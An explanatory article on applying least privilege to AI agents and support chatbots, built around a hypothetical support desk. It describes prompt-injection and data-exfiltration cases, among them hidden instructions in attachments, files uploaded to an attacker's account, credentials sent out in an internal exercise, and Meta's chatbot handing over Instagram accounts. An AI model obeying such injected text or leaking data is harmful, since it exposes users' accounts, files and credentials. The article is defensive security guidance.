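Haddix's example is Clawdbot, an agent with access to its owner's computer, including email and a browser already logged in to the owner's accounts. It also keeps a memory between sessions. If the owner connects it to WhatsApp, it uses the owner's phone number, so every message sent to that number becomes input to the agent. Haddix says the owner used to have to trust only the people who might borrow the laptop, and now has to worry about anyone who can send a message. The developers left out guardrails on purpose. Haddix respects their honesty about it, but thinks many users don't realise what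 they are installing.

In that issue, Rahul Sood recommends running Clawdbot on a separate machine, such as a cheap rented server or an old Mac Mini, and giving it a spare phone number for WhatsApp. He also recommends keeping its working files under version control, so that the owner can undo changes, and giving it only what he would give a new contractor on the first day. Separate accounts matter as much as a separate machine, because an agent on its own machine can still delete everything in its owner's main inbox if the owner has logged it in there.

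### Five steps for the support desk

A company can apply least privilege to an AI feature in five steps. Haddix recommends the first three, and the last two come from others.

The first step is to list everything the assistant can read, call or send to, and the credentials it uses. Haddix gives this advice about the AI tools on developers' machines in *The New Perimeter* (Executive Offense, 1 May 2026), and also tells companies to check what access employees have granted to AI products. He writes that in April 2026 an attacker got into internal systems at the web-hosting company Vercel through an AI office product that one employee had connected to a company Google account with broad permissions. The support desk's list would include the ticket system, the customer database, every API key, and anything that can send text out, such as email. The company should disconnect anything on the list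 that nobody can justify.

The second step is to run each query with the rights of the person asking. Haddix told AI Cyber Magazine that the easiest flaw to find in customer chatbots is that they can look up anybody's account. He advises tying each agent to an account that can reach only the data it needs, but an account limited to the orders table can still read every customer's orders. The per-user access control he recommended to South prevents this. AWS's *Secure agent tool usage* describes how such control should work, with the system authorising every tool call before running it, using the identities of both the agent and the original user.

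The support desk's database query could end with `WHERE order_id = ? AND customer_id = ?`. The model supplies the order ID, and the application takes the customer ID from the customer's login session, which the model can't change.

This protects less when an employee makes the request. An employee who asks for a summary of the day's tickets may have the right to see thousands of customers' records, and an instruction hidden in an attachment would run with those rights.

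The third step, separating reading from writing, helps with that. Haddix says that companies must scope agents as read-only or write-only. The part of the assistant that summarises tickets needs to read them, but doesn't need to issue refunds. A separate refund tool can accept just an order number and an amount, and enforce its own limits. Brooker (2026) gives the example of a rule, written in ordinary code outside the agent, that allows only one refund per order and caps it at the purchase price. This rule lets the company calculate the most it could lose. If the refund tool also checks whose order it is, a customer who has spent $200 can't get more than $200 back, regardless of what the model outputs.

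Fourth, the company should restrict outgoing connections, because attackers need a way to get stolen data out. Anthropic blocks network access by default in the sandbox for Claude Code, its coding agent. But data can also leak through permitted addresses. In an attack on Cowork, apparently the one that PromptArmor demonstrated, Claude uploaded the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The network filter allowed the upload because Cowork needs access to Anthropic's address. Anthropic now also checks that each request carries the session's own credentials.

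Even emails to an agent's own user can leak data. Willison (2026), in *638 posts tagged “security”*, a page of his blog, discusses a Microsoft agent that could send such emails without approval. Outside images in the emails could send data to an attacker, as they can in a chat window. The support assistant should email only the address on the customer's account, using a template without outside images.

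The fifth step is to require a person's approval for irreversible actions. SE Radio and Brauchler's Black Hat slides both include this step. Approval works badly if people have to give it constantly. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of its requests and paid less attention as the requests added up. The 93% doesn't prove carelessness by itself, since most requests may have been fine. Still, the support desk should save approvals for actions like large refunds and account closures.

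The person also has to see what they are approving. One of Brauchler's slides shows a user agreeing to a friend request while the model calls a function that transfers money. The application should therefore generate the approval message from the actual tool call rather than let the model describe it.

### What a successful attacker can still do

Suppose the attacker has fooled the model completely. The five steps would change the outcome roughly like this, if the company set the approval limit for refunds at $50:

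| What the attacker tries | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Asking in the chat for other people's orders | The assistant can return any customer's record | The database returns only the attacker's own orders |
| Hiding instructions in a ticket attachment | The assistant can search customer records and send them out | The assistant can read only the day's tickets and has no way to send them out, but its summary may be false |
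| Demanding refunds | Any amount, on any order, repeatedly | The purchase price at most, once per order, on the attacker's own orders, with an employee approving anything above $50 |
| Closing someone else's account | The account closes at once | The system refuses, because the attacker isn't logged in as the owner |

The false summary is the most serious remaining problem. An employee might read in it that a manager has already agreed to a refund, and then approve the refund. Access limits can't stop the model from writing something false, so employees need a link to the original ticket.

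The limits also inconvenience honest customers. The assistant won't answer someone asking about a gift that a relative ordered, so they will have to wait for an employee.

### What Haddix's clients had connected

One client connected an LLM to an agent that pulled in its sales data, support tickets, wiki pages and inventory of IT systems, to make the assistant smarter. The model belonged to OpenAI, so the company was sending all of this, including security information, to an outside supplier. The harm came from connecting every source to an outside model without a security review, and it required no attacker. Video Highlight, summarizing what may be the same case, blames poor communication between the engineers and the security team.

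Haddix told South that how much of this to accept depends on a company's appetite for risk, and that many companies already trust Microsoft with their data. A company that can afford the engineers can run its own model instead. This keeps the data away from the supplier but doesn't protect against prompt injection, since the agent can still read the same sources.

Haddix's team made a security firm's agent fetch the testers' data. The firm had chosen to let the agent bring material from the open internet into a system that analysts relied on. It couldn't block internet access, because the agent's job included looking up attackers. It could have kept the results separate from its trusted records until an analyst had checked them, though the checking would have taken up some of the time the agent was meant to save.

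The August 2025 issue of Executive Offense mentions two more cases from a conference talk. At a healthcare company, Haddix used prompt injection to get into internal systems. At another company, he leaked API keys and reached Jira, which holds work tickets, and Salesforce, which holds customer data. He gives only the outcomes, but they imply that the healthcare company's AI feature had some route to the internal systems, and that someone at the other company had put keys where the model or one of its tools could read them. Haddix told AI Cyber Magazine that his team had often taken control of agents whose keys allowed far more access than necessary.

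### Meta's support assistant

In the largest public example, attackers took over Instagram accounts at the end of May 2026 by asking Meta's AI support assistant for help. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that they briefly defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and of the US Space Force's most senior enlisted member. Meta gave the total as 20,225 accounts in a notice filed with the state of Maine (Roth, 2026, *Hackers likely hijacked over 20,000 Instagram accounts with Meta’s AI chatbot*).

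Meta's AI chatbot could attach a new email address to an Instagram account and then send a password-reset code to that address. According to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*, it did this without verifying identity, and hijacks reportedly continued for a day after Meta announced a fix. Meta blamed a bug. Willison thinks the case hardly counts as prompt injection, and he seems right, since the attackers mostly just asked the chatbot to change the email address. A filter for known injections would probably have let their polite requests through.

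Running the assistant with the user's rights is harder here, because people who have forgotten their password can't log in. Until they prove who they are, they should have no rights over the account. A fixed rule could restrict the code to an email address or phone number already on the account. People who had lost access to both would then need a slower check by a human. Krebs on Security cites a complaint that Instagram's existing recovery process could take weeks, and Meta presumably gave the assistant these powers to shorten that wait.

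The attackers said their method failed on accounts with multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to the owner's phone. If so, a check that the assistant couldn't override protected those accounts, even though the assistant would follow the attackers' instructions.

### Designs that assume the model is fooled

Several of Haddix's seven measures only make a successful injection less likely. Other designers start from the assumption that it will succeed.

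Brauchler, a technical director at the security consultancy NCC Group, says that a company can trust a model only as much as the least trustworthy text the model has read. He concludes that a model that has read text from strangers should have no access to sensitive data or actions. The application can take tools away from the model when such text arrives, or divide the work between two models.

His example is a shopping assistant that uses two models. One has no dangerous tools, and it reads the customer reviews and picks a raincoat. The second can make purchases, but it receives only the coat's product number, not the reviews. A malicious review may cause the first model to recommend the wrong coat, but it can't make that model place an order, and the customer still has to confirm the purchase. The protection holds as long as the first model can pass on only simple values, such as a number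 or a choice from a list, because free text could carry the attack to the second model.

On the support desk, the model that reads attachments could return an order number and one of ten complaint types. The model with the refund tool would never receive the customer's letter, so it couldn't respond to an unusual request in it. The main drawback of Brauchler's design is that the assistant gets worse at jobs that require both understanding a stranger's text and acting on it.

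*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, a system that recovers some of that flexibility. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model, which has no tools, extracts the values the program needs from the untrusted text. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks every tool call against the company's rules.

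If an employee asks CaMeL to send a customer a summary of their ticket, CaMeL writes the program before any model reads the ticket, so hidden text can't add a step. The ticket might still supply a false email address, but a rule can forbid sending customer data to an address taken from a ticket. The guarantee depends on these rules, which someone has to write and maintain, and it doesn't prevent a false summary. The revised paper reports that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks on AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents, compared with 84% for a system without this protection. The gap could be larger for a company whose tasks often depend on instructions in documents.

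Anthropic's containment lets the model read untrusted text but limits the environment around it. Cowork, for instance, runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with access only to the folders the user has chosen and not to the user's stored passwords. If the model acts against the user, it can ruin the files in those folders, but it can't reach the rest of the computer unless the user has connected other services. The upload attack showed that those files can also leak through any permitted connection.

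Containment also covers a case that the other two designs handle less well. In an internal exercise, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into giving Claude a harmful prompt, and Claude sent out the employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. The instruction came from the user, whom both Brauchler's design and CaMeL treat as trustworthy, although one of CaMeL's rules might still have blocked the transfer. Anthropic concludes that only limits on files and network connections would have stopped the transfer.

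Those limits also caused problems. When the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working, until Anthropic moved the part that handles conversation with the user outside the machine. Customers' security software also couldn't monitor activity inside the machine, and the logs Anthropic now provides don't replace live monitoring. But containment can also make an agent more useful. Claude Code's sandbox cut permission requests by 84%, because the agent could work freely inside it. The standard isolation software held up in all of Anthropic's products, but the network filter its engineers had built themselves failed in the upload attack. That is a reason for a small team to buy or reuse these parts.

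The support desk probably doesn't need all of these measures. It handles only a few kinds of request, so per-user queries and fixed refund rules address most of the risk. Brauchler's two-model split makes sense for attachments. CaMeL and virtual machines are more useful for agents that do open-ended work, where nobody can list the allowed actions in advance.

### Testing the agent

*The New Perimeter* describes how Haddix's firm, Arcanum, has changed its tests. In an "assumed breach" test, the client gives the testers a foothold, such as an employee's password, and they see how far they can get. Arcanum now offers to start from a compromised AI environment, such as a developer's machine with coding agents on it. Haddix writes that clients are consistently surprised by how much the testers could reach from there, because the clients think of AI tools as productivity software and forget how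 many credentials the tools hold.

A company can do a simple version itself. Brauchler suggests replacing every model in the design with an attacker, on paper, and working out what that attacker could do. The support desk's engineers can then try it by logging in as a test customer and calling the model's tools directly. They request another customer's order, a refund above the purchase price and a message to an unknown address. All three requests should fail. This test doesn't depend on anyone finding a clever prompt, so the result still holds when the company changes models. The engineers should repeat it whenever someone adds a tool or widens a permission.

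They also need to attack the assistant through its normal inputs, since testing the tools directly won't reveal a misleading summary. Haddix (2026) has published practice labs for this, including one in June on attacking an agent in a ticketing system. He ends his January issue by encouraging readers to build with AI tools but test them like any other software with access to "your crown jewels".
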